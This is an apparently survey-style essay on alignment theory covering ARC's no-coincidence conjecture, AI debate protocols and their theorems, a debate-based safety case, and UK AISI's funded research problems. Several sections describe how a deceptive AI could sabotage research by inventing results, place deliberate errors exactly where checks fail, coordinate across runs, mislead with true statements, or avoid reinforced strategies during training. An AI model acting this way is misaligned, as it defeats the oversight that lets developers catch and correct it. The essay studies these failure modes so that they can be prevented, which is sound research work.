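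Property P is a coincidence because it would be extremely rare if circuits behaved like random shufflings of their inputs. For n = 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such outputs is about a thousand. The chance of getting none is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, and for general n it is about e to the power −2ⁿ.

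Some circuits have the property anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones, so it never produces a hit. The advice string could describe this, and V could check it from the gates. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some feature that a short advice string can describe and V can quickly check, while hardly any random circuits have a feature that would pass the check.

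V must accept every circuit that has property P, but it may also accept some that don't. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n has, by the same kind of estimate, about a 37 percent chance of having the property. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that have it, and since there may be no visible difference between those and the rest, Neyman expects V to accept the rest as well. Allowing these errors is what makes V a verifier of heuristic arguments. If V could never wrongly accept a circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most specialists doubt. NP = coNP is the claim that whenever a large search has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

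Neyman reached this version after finding flaws in earlier ones. The first concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. But some natural kinds of random circuit nearly always give a constant output, so there was no coincidence to explain, and V could work without advice by trying a few inputs. The next concerned circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. Trying a few inputs was no longer enough, but these random circuits still didn't behave like random functions. Reversible circuits seem to avoid both problems. If someone found another trick that made the conjecture trivial, Neyman would revise it again.

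### What would follow for a neural network

ARC hopes that every surprising behaviour of a trained network has an explanation in its internal structure, one that a computer could use even if no person could understand it. A trained network makes far better predictions than one with random parameters, so its success is surprising in the same sense as property P. Neyman writes that if the conjecture were false, ARC might lose faith in this hope and change direction, unless only the conjecture's wording was at fault.

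Much less would follow if the conjecture were true, because good advice would exist but there would be no limit on how long it takes to find. ARC needs to find explanations for very large networks with a reasonable amount of computation. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, points out that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled until its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's parameters were scrambled like that, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC's answer is to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears, an approach the conjecture doesn't cover.

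V might also work for a reason unrelated to structure. Neyman admits this, and thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason. Property P is also exact, whereas a network's success is a matter of degree and depends on data from the world. An ARC researcher would need several more assumptions to connect V to the vault problem.

The conjecture therefore looks more useful as a test of ARC's hope than as a step towards fulfilling it, but it will be hard to use even as a test. Since NP = coNP would imply the conjecture, an outright refutation would also prove that NP and coNP differ, which has been an open problem for decades. A proof is also unlikely. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists proving the conjecture as an open problem, but Neyman suspects that if it is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics,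 because they can't rule out a circuit that has property P by luck. He thinks it is more realistic to look for a particular V that probably works. A refutation that relied on a widely accepted assumption would also be informative.

### Progress by late 2026

Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture by October 2026. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* strengthens it under an extra assumption called Reduction-Regularity. The argument repeatedly converts V into a stricter verifier that rejects at least a fixed fraction of the circuits the previous one wrongly accepted. If the fraction is one half, 14 rounds reduce an error rate of 1 percent to below one in a million. A defender of the conjecture replied to the post that they saw no particular reason to believe the extra assumption.

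The estimate of property P's rarity also depends on the unproved claim that random reversible circuits look like random shufflings to any efficient observer. Gowers conjectured this too. According to *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026), the conjecture remains wide open, and a proof would show that P ≠ NP.

ARC has made more progress on a related idea, the matching sampling principle. This is the claim that, for any type of network and any degree of precision, some "mechanistic" method estimates average behaviour at least as well as running the network on random inputs. The principle grew out of work on *Low probability estimation*, an attempt to measure failures too rare to turn up in tests.

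Winer illustrates "mechanistic" with the problem of estimating the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 600 score +1. Sampling gives an estimate of 0.2, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. A mechanistic estimate starts from the assumption that the scores are balanced and unrelated, so the 1,000 results are evidence only about those 1,000 numbers. Their total of 200, divided by a billion, gives about 0.0000002. Avoiding extrapolation matters for safety because a deceptive system may behave well on exactly the inputs that people check.

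ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network more efficiently than sampling does. It computes the statistics of each layer's signals from those of the layer before. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve on it. The algorithm's guarantee is an average over networks with random parameters, but the parameters of a trained network are not random. For trained networks, the estimator needs advice about their structure, and Winer says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example. He also concedes that "mechanistic" has no clear definition, so the principle is only partly formal.

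### How far ARC has moved from the vault

The strongest published criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its agenda. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi 2025) argues that some of what a network does has no deeper explanation. For example, a network learns that "Obama" follows "Barack" because that is how people write. An explanation of the network must take such facts as given. It is then unclear what would prevent an explanation from also taking as given that "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to", which could conceal a model that is waiting for a chance to misbehave.

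Matolcsi mainly argues that the plan won't work, not that ARC has forgotten what it was for. But an ARC researcher came close to conceding that it had. He replied that, in his personal opinion, the best case for the agenda was an intermediate goal, a framework for heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He thought such a framework would probably be useful for something, and that the safety applications were partly a proof of concept and open to revision. Matolcsi answered that even this goal required a way to handle brute facts. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that no realistic safety application could avoid the problem.

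Another researcher, who had recently returned to ARC, gave a firmer answer in 2026. ARC now intends to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, such as why a chess program is less likely to win after losing its queen. Its method takes only facts about outside data as given and prefers simple ones, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack." The claim that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method wouldn't accept it as given. The researcher denied that this was a shell game, since ARC will no longer be able to blame messy data if it can't explain networks in closed settings like chess.

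This is a good answer to the charge that the agenda can't fail, but it doesn't show that success would help with the vault. Mechanistic anomaly detection was the part of the agenda most relevant to the tampered camera, and Winer lists it as optional. He says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, that he can't begin to explain how it would work, and that it is mostly on hold.

The main plan is now to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train it until the estimate is very low. The estimate requires someone to supply a mathematical function that specifies which outcomes are bad. If the function scores only what the camera shows, even a perfect estimator will give a perfect score to a plan to steal the diamond and fake the footage. Winer recognizes that an AI system could improve the world or merely persuade its user that the world has improved, and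 he regards telling the two apart as a technical problem that ARC's tools would have to handle. This is very nearly the problem that the 2021 report set out to solve. Winer considers the question of what to align a system to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

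## Debate between AI systems: a theorem revised after experiments, 2018–2026

Developers train many AI systems by having people rate their answers and making highly rated answers more likely. If the raters can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good, training rewards whatever looks good to them. This is how the diamond vault's reporter could learn to describe what people would believe from the footage. An expert may need days to check a long contract or a large change to a program, and future systems may give answers that no expert can check alone.

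Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second AI system to point out what the raters miss. The two systems play a game:

1. Both see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the debate and decides which of them said the most useful true things.
4. One side's gain is the other's loss, and both train to win.

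"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of passports, or compare the beaches and the weather. If both debaters are strong, the one line of argument they follow is evidence about all the lines they could have followed, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which moves were best.

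The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regarded this as an empirical question for any particular setting. In a first test, two AI debaters revealed pixels of handwritten digits to a simple image classifier. With four pixels per image, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 percent.

### The 2018 theorem

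For the mathematics, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. They proved the following:

*For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate of polynomial length, gives the right answer.*

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computer takes. A computer can keep reusing the same memory, so the class includes questions that would take any real computer longer than the age of the universe.

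For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion). She also states how many are in the lower half, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then divides that half the same way. After 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does some addition and one short test, and Alice can win only by giving the right total.

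But Bob has to know which half is wrong, and to find out he may have to count the primes himself. The theorem allows this because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It limits the length of the debate and the judge's work, but not how much computation an honest debater needs. A real honest debater might lose to a liar because refuting the lie takes too much computation. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

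### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported in December 2020 on tests in which people played both the debaters and the judges. They used physics questions, including problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At first, dishonest debaters could rely on familiar tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them:

- Dishonest debaters evaded questions, so each side now had to state explicit claims, and the debate continued with one claim and one objection to it.
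- They made ambiguous statements and later chose the most convenient meaning. Under a rule meant for AI debaters, an opponent could question a saved copy of the speaker that didn't know how the debate had gone on.
- They exaggerated. If a claim is 98 percent likely to be true, a debater who calls it 99.99 percent likely will look better 98 percent of the time. The new rules scored the accuracy of the probabilities instead of counting wins.

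The last problem they found had no such fix. A dishonest debater could often give an argument that both sides knew was wrong, even though neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest illustration uses a number more than 600 digits long. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime. However, the test doesn't reveal any factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime because

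1. it has no prime factor below X, and
2. it has no prime factor above X.

At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater can split each range into smaller ones. Almost none of the ranges that anyone checks will contain a factor.

The honest debater can offer a proof that the test is reliable, but the opponent can reply that the proof has a mistake and that they can't say where. The judge now has two long arguments, and every step checked so far looks fine in both. Random checks don't help much either, because if one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking ten steps at random will find it only 1 percent of the time.

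Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. But as far as they could tell, for every physics question they had studied, someone could build an obfuscated argument that they couldn't distinguish from an honest one. In their recipe, the debater chooses a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, many of the subclaims will probably be false, but the debater never has to find out which.

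Honest arguments could also be long and fragile. Two had reached around 30 steps with less than half of each written out. The honest side could often win only if the judge was at least 99 percent confident about a single step.

Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. The experiments showed that people could often create it in ordinary language, without any cryptography. The 2018 theorem was still true, but it didn't apply to debaters with limited time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can essentially trust only conclusions that the honest debater has enough computing resources to verify. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to be verified this way.

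### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, included the debaters' costs in the theorem. They model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. The simplest version of their protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of the reasoning behind her answer.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
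3. A person judges that step, and the result decides the debate.

The honest side needs only slightly more computation than the task requires, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also stays the same no matter how long the reasoning is. In principle, a developer could train a system to draft long contracts while showing human raters only a few sentences of each.

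People don't always give the same answer, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and says there is a 75 percent chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, several raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 percent. The researchers also checked this theorem in Lean, mainly to learn the language. Applying it to real raters still requires the bridging assumption that a panel of them behaves like the oracle.

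*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies efficient protocols that use a single AI system, with no opponent, for the same kind of computation.

The 2023 protocol requires Alice to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible because an AI system may have learned shortcuts that people can't follow. If it solves a problem in 1,000 steps and would need another 1,000 to explain each one to a person, the complete explanation has a million steps. Letting Alice list her own 1,000 steps and explain only the one Bob chooses would take 2,000 steps in total, but it would bring back the obfuscated arguments problem. If neither of them can tell whether the individual steps are right, Alice can give a list with exactly one mistake in an unknown place, and Bob may have to expand all 1,000 steps to find it.

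### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced a protocol that no longer requires Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Bob is like a programmer reviewing someone else's code who can't find the bug but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for more tests.

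The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward that is larger on average when Bob's estimate is closer to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then gives a few subclaims whose truth or falsity would settle the claim.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. These imply a new probability for the original claim.
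4. If the new probability differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains by the size of the difference on average. If it differs in the other direction, she loses by the same amount.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with Bob's estimate for that subclaim.
6. When they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge, the human answer takes the place of Bob's new probability.

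Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes also increase by a fixed factor from one round to the next.

This changes the example with the long number. Suppose Alice says it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into 100 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor, when exactly one does. Bob says that exactly one of her 100 claims is false and that each has a 99 percent chance of being true. These estimates agree with his opening view that the number isn't prime, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them with it.

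Alice now has to choose a range. To keep the example short, suppose a person can settle that range immediately. If Alice says that 99 percent is too low, she will be right 99 times out of 100, gaining 0.01 each time, and wrong once, losing 0.99, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would have to know where the factor is.

If Alice is honest and Bob is not, Bob must eventually start telling the truth or contradict the human judge at the end. Either way, his estimates will be inconsistent. Alice can predict the direction of the error, and because the stakes have been increasing, she will gain more than all she lost earlier.

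### Stability and what the guarantee requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. First, if Alice is honest, knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument, she can expect at least a certain reward, whatever Bob does. Second, for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that requires a limited amount of extra computation and reduces her average reward in proportion to how often she is wrong. Together, the results imply that Alice earns more reward for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

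An argument is stable, with a factor of ρ, if the following holds at every step:

*If the chance of error on each subclaim is at most p, the chance of error on the main claim is at most ρ × p.*

Suppose 400 out of 600 studies find that a drug works. The majority would disappear only if about 100 of those 400 were wrong. Each of the 400 would then have about a one in four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 percent chance of being wrong.

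In a proof with 100 steps, one mistake is enough to ruin the conclusion. If each step has a 1 percent chance of being wrong and no two steps are wrong together, the proof is certain to contain a mistake, so ρ is 100. Any argument is stable with ρ equal to its number of subclaims, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the individual chances. The condition is useful only when ρ is much smaller than that number.

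Developers need to run roughly ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal, where d is the number of levels in the argument. With five levels, this is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and about 10 billion if ρ is 100.

The original definition of stability wrongly used conditional probabilities (how likely one subclaim is given others), which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's six authors found the error and corrected it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead, according to the July 2026 version.

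If Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it when it is false, but he may also defeat it when it is true, because the protocol doesn't distinguish the two cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accurately describe this as a limit on usefulness, not safety, though a protocol that rejected every argument would be safe in the same sense. The honest proof in Barnes and Christiano's example needs every step to be right, so it is probably unstable, and the new protocol may reject it along with the obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

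The upper limit on the size of Bob's strategy is also higher than "limited" may suggest. It grows by a factor of about eight with every extra subclaim per round, so Alice can offer only a few at a time, though a practical Bob might need a much smaller strategy. The proof shows that a small enough strategy exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. It constructs the strategy by repeatedly correcting Bob's estimates against the true answers, which nobody has, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can run this procedure.

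### The theorem inside a safety case

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer might use such a theorem. They imagine an AI company with a slightly superhuman research system in a data centre with no outside connection. The system works on a question for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The main risk they consider is that the system sabotages the research, for example by inventing results. The sketch also helped shape AISI's research agenda.

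The argument that the system is safe has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the debate game, meaning that neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a chosen limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

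A theorem about debate supports parts of the first two claims. For the first, it can show that an equilibrium exists for debaters with realistic computing power. For the second, Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with a hypothetical process that considers every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every branch. A theorem can show that a short debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, but the developer still has to argue that the process would give true answers.

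*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that safety cases for AI alignment have moved away from established practice. They tend to justify a system after it is developed, whereas older industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly escapes this criticism, since it describes a system that doesn't exist yet and identifies evidence that researchers still need. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong safety argument from it with current techniques.

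### Reaching the equilibrium

The first claim requires the developer to show that training found an equilibrium, not just that one exists. Buhl and colleagues point out that computers can quickly solve small games of this type by listing all the strategies in a table. But nobody can list the strategies of a large neural network, and training might settle on something much worse than the equilibrium in the theorem. A model might also avoid strategies that training would otherwise reinforce, and Buhl and colleagues consider the lack of a guarantee against this a major gap.

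The theorem also requires training to get very close to optimal play. For an argument with five levels and a ρ of 4, the formula guarantees that Alice is right at least 95 percent of the time only if each debater's average reward is within about 1/410,000 of a point of the best it could get, when the last round is worth up to one point. Alice must also have a stable argument for all but about one question in 410,000, and know the answers to all its subclaims equally often. Real training might do well without meeting these conditions, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

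### Errors that judges share

In the theorem, the human oracle is correct by definition. Suppose the judges always accept a passing test as proof that a system's log is intact. If the test passes after the system has deleted the log, "the log is intact" still counts as the correct answer. An honest debater who says the log is gone will lose, and further training will make the mistake more consistent.

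Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over many debates, so only systematic errors concern them. A developer could look for these by comparing human judgements with known answers in mathematics, but people may make different mistakes on questions with no known answer. In the sketch, a model that imitates human judges decides the debates, so the developer must also show that it imitates them accurately.

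Even if people judge every simple claim correctly, the combined argument can mislead them. Alice might use "safe" to mean "passed its tests" in one subclaim and "will not harm anyone" in another. Both subclaims could be true, but together they would prove nothing. The earlier rules included cross-examination to prevent this. Prover-estimator debate deals with obfuscated arguments but leaves out cross-examination, so the weakness returns. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol can handle both problems.

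### Correct answers and honest ones

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. This makes the second claim easier to formalize, but honesty and correctness are different. A forecaster can honestly report a mistaken belief, and a salesman can mislead a customer without saying anything false. The sketch allows for the possibility of misleading someone with true statements. A research paper might contain only true statements but present them so that readers draw the wrong conclusion, and a debate about whether the paper contains false claims might not reveal this.

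Barnes and Christiano had the broader goal of learning everything a model knows, so that if it recommended a plan because of certain consequences, people would hear about them. A system that answers every question correctly may still not mention a consequence nobody asked about. It may also know things it can't defend step by step, such as which experiment looks promising, because it learned them from thousands of examples.

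Honesty isn't sufficient for safety either. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), debaters can be honest and keep to the task while the transcript still discloses information it shouldn't. Buhl and colleagues list the step from honest answers to aligned behaviour as an open problem.

### A small error rate over many actions

The fourth claim depends on how many mistakes a small error rate allows. Suppose the research system takes 10,000 actions in one run and gets 0.1 percent of them wrong, which makes ten mistakes. Suppose also that a false result reaches the final paper only if three particular checks all go wrong.

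If the mistakes are random and independent, the chance that all three checks fail is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. But a system trying to produce the false result could put three of its ten mistakes in exactly those checks and succeed every time, with the same error rate. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error has the worst possible effect and ask whether the system can make enough errors in one run to produce the false result. To rule that out in this example, the system must make fewer than three mistakes, an error rate below 0.03 percent.

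This is a much stricter target than 95 percent accuracy. In the earlier example with five levels, the theorem guarantees an error rate of 0.03 percent only if Alice lacks a stable argument or doesn't know the answers on at most about one question in 70 million.

A low average error rate also doesn't rule out several mistakes in the same run. A system that averages one mistake every ten runs has an error rate of only 0.001 percent. Over 30 runs, that is three mistakes, and the system could make them all in one run. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the system to coordinate between runs, although Buhl and colleagues note that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

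They would also have a version of the system check the final paper in several debates and use the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate misses a false paper 10 percent of the time, and the misses are independent, three debates will all miss it 0.1 percent of the time. But if the debates fail because the judges share a blind spot, a false paper that passes one debate will pass the others too, and the chance stays at 10 percent.

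### What experiments have tested

The published experiments have used much simpler debates. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes studies from 2023 and 2024 with human and AI judges. The judges were more accurate when two debaters defended opposing answers than when a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Many of the mistakes judges made with human advisers happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

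These results support debate as an improvement on hearing only one side. However, Buhl and colleagues report that the benefit appeared when debaters had information that the judge lacked, and had not been reproduced in studies where this difference was small or absent. Quoting a document can help a judge who hasn't read it, but may not help a judge who can read everything and still can't follow the reasoning. Most of the studies also used the same reading-comprehension questions and debates with few levels, which left little room for obfuscated arguments to develop, and they were done too early to test prover-estimator debate.

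In 2025, Buhl and colleagues still considered it an open question whether training reliably reaches an equilibrium, whether unstable arguments are common, and whether obfuscated arguments appear as the theory predicts. The July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper reports no experiments of its own and cites the same studies from 2023 and 2024. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend that experimenters give the debaters different roles, ask for explicit probabilities, and update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces a well-trained opponent. Researchers could then use questions with known answers to test whether Alice stops using obfuscated arguments, and how many true answers Bob rejects along with the obfuscated arguments.

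## Giving mathematical problems to outside theorists and AI systems, 2025–2026

In most of the work so far, the people who proved the theorems had also written the problems, so they knew what the theorems were for. In 2025, AISI began offering problems to specialists who had never worked on AI safety. Around the same time, AI systems began to solve open problems in pure mathematics. Both the specialists and the AI systems work from a written problem statement and may never learn what it leaves out.

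### From a safety case to a list of problems

UK AISI's alignment team published its research agenda in May 2025. The team thought that researchers often choose the wrong problems because they can't see how their work fits with everyone else's. They turn to problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that matter more. The team's remedy has four steps:

1. Take a proposed way of aligning AI, such as debate, and sketch the safety case that a developer would have to make for it.
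2. Find the claims that nobody can yet support.
3. Restate these gaps, where possible, as well-defined problems in an existing field.
4. Find experts in that field who don't work on alignment, and fund them to solve the problems.

For example, the safety case for debate has to show that a system will behave as well in use as it did in training. This would be easier if developers could search for situations in which a model would misbehave, a problem the team calls "eliciting bad contexts". Researchers who study the insides of neural networks then have a narrower target than explaining a whole network, and debate researchers can assume that someone else will solve that problem.

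This improves on earlier practice, when outsiders had to reconstruct the argument behind MIRI's choice of topics. AISI writes the argument first and derives the topics from it.

### The Alignment Project

AISI pays for much of this through the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in summer 2025 with over £15 million. In the launch announcement, AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that the safety community underrates. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, advertised the project on a forum for Lean users. Irving (2025) wrote in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* that a main aim was to bring in more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification, including people new to safety.

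By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The UK government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, reported the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. That averages about £450,000 per project, and UK AISI offers up to £1 million, or occasionally more. UK AISI's August 2026 summary of the first round gave the amount and the number of projects but no research results, so for now readers can judge only the problems.

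### How much of the purpose reaches the solver

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the problems by academic discipline and suggests that readers skip to their own field. Most groups of problems have a paragraph headed "Why this matters", but the individual questions vary widely in how much of that explanation they include.

One of the best problems is in UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll showed that when an employer doesn't know everything a worker might do, the best contract pays the worker a fixed share of the output. His proof assumes that the worker can't do anything, such as sabotage, that would severely harm the employer. AISI doesn't want to assume this about an AI system, so it asks what arrangement is best without the assumption, given that a safer system may also be less useful. An economist can see from the question what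 an answer must do, and a reader would notice if a paper restored the assumption without saying so.

Some proposals have independent AI systems check one another, and another question on that page is what precise definition of "independence" these proposals need in order to work. Answering it requires looking at a proposal, so the purpose of the definition is part of the success condition.

In contrast, UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks why batch normalization, a common way of rescaling the signals inside a neural network, is so effective. AISI wants either to understand such mysteries or to have reasonable assurance that they don't matter, because someone who can predict training might be able to steer it away from deception. But a theorist could explain batch normalization completely without learning anything about deception. This link between understanding training and preventing deception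 resembles the one Soares drew between counterfactual reasoning and safety, which was plausible but too general to show when the work had stopped being relevant to safety.

The request for a formal definition of honesty falls somewhere in between. Debate currently rewards correct answers, and UK AISI hopes that a theorem about honesty would not require arguments to be as stable or use as much computing power. This is a reason to want an easier theorem, but the reason to want honesty itself, that a deceptive system could hide information people need to stay safe, appears much earlier in the agenda. A theorist who read only the request might choose a definition because it simplifies the proof, even if it let a system mislead people with true statements. The agenda also describes honesty as "relatively easy to be precise about", even though it asks for a definition.

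### Unexploitable search

Unexploitable search is probably the hardest of these problems to state. A request such as "Write this program" or "Which experiment should we run next?" has many correct answers, so a misaligned system could choose among them to suit itself even if training ensures that its answers are correct. AISI's post *Unexploitable search* gives the example of a system whose research advice is always sound but never mentions what the researchers have overlooked.

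In the formal version, a visible reward R measures how well an output does the task, and the system may also be pursuing a secret reward S. The problem is to design a training game in which a successful player scores nearly as high on R as it otherwise could, but can't do well on S. A second version leaves out S and limits how much hidden information the system can encode in its choices. AISI cares mainly about the first version, but the second is easier to define because nobody has to specify S.

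One obvious approach is to make the system choose at random among good outputs. In its list entry, AISI asks for a method with "the right kind of randomness". The kind matters because, if developers measure randomness by how much the text varies, a system can score highly by changing variable names each time while planting the same security hole in every program.

The post therefore proposes a game:

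1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice produces an output.
3. If Bob's test doesn't label her output evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an output with a similar visible reward that passes his test.

Alice doesn't know which test Bob has chosen, so favouring any one type of output is risky for her. The first goal is that no more than half of her outputs be bad. Even this modest goal requires assuming that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar reward, and AISI has not yet defined "near".

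Whether a 50 percent chance of a flaw in each output is useful protection depends on how many flaws an attacker needs. If there are 20 outputs and the chances are independent, randomness protects well against a plot that requires a flaw in all 20, which will succeed about once in a million attempts. It gives almost no protection against an attacker who needs only one flaw and will fail about once in a million attempts.

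A commenter argued that the game could make a well-behaved system worse. Bob could choose a test that labels harmless outputs "evil", and Alice would have to produce some harmful ones to avoid losing. A defender of the proposal replied that Bob would do better with narrower tests, most of which would have nothing to do with safety, so Alice could stay almost entirely good. But the defender conceded that ruling out every harmful output would require a very strong assumption, which probably fails for hidden weaknesses in code.

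Another objection was that the example about research advice doesn't fit the formal problem, because advice that mentions the overlooked flaw is better advice, and a good visible reward should already favour it. This is true if the people who set the reward can recognize the flaw once someone points it out. The formal problem is needed when the flaw is too subtle for them to recognize even then, or when harm builds up over many outputs. A mathematician who was given only R and S would have no reason to notice the difference between these cases.

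### Working without the whole argument

AISI believes that most of its questions are modular, meaning that they don't depend on progress elsewhere and people can understand them without "a full picture of the debate safety case". If so, ten times as many theorists could work on alignment without running out of problems.

Mathematicians have succeeded before by dividing a problem into pieces and working on them separately. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on a forum for Lean users, the mathematician Timothy Chow mentions the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem that people could prove only this way. Mathematicians could check that the pieces fitted together because the theorem and its pieces were all mathematics, whereas a safety case also contains claims about people and trained networks.

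Understanding a question is easier than recognizing an adequate answer. Theorists who get stuck often add an assumption, and someone has to decide whether the result is still useful. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues required arguments to be stable, they could explain that this made debate less useful but not less safe, because they knew what the protocol was for. An outside specialist might add a similar condition without realizing that it excludes the cases that matter.

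A specialist may not notice an assumption that is customary in their field. UK AISI expects its methods to guarantee success in all but a small fraction of cases. As AISI notes in its agenda, learning theorists normally treat the remaining failures as random, whereas a capable AI system might choose where they occur. A theorist who followed the usual convention could prove an excellent bound that didn't support the safety case. AISI has anticipated this mistake and lists a separate question about how to limit what a system can do when the guarantee fails.

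Solutions can also interfere with one another. Another of AISI's goals is to prevent what it calls exploration hacking, in which models avoid strategies that training would reinforce. *Unexploitable search* warns that Alice and Bob might collude to do this if they share the same bad goals. Someone who worked only on the search game could solve it and make exploration hacking worse.

AISI is probably right that a specialist can start work without knowing the full safety case. But someone who knows it must still read the finished theorem and its assumptions, and 60 projects will produce many theorems.

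### A notion too large to define first

A commenter on the agenda questioned whether some of the listed ideas could be formalized in advance. The commenter expected formalization to work for ideas much smaller than the whole alignment problem, because their definitions can take a reasonable background for granted. "Systematic human error" didn't seem small enough to the commenter. In a sufficiently detailed model of a person, every error is systematic, so a full definition would require a theory of human judgement. The commenter thought researchers should instead study how to build up such a concept safely, or how to get it from a system that has learned it.

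The reply avoids defining human error. It assumes that people are wrong about some unknown fraction of questions, at most ε. If errors on that scale could reverse the result of a debate, the protocol should report that it is uncertain.

A few errors would not overturn a conclusion backed by a large majority of studies, but they might invalidate a proof that needs every step. For such a proof, the protocol would report uncertainty, much as prover-estimator debate may reject an unstable argument.

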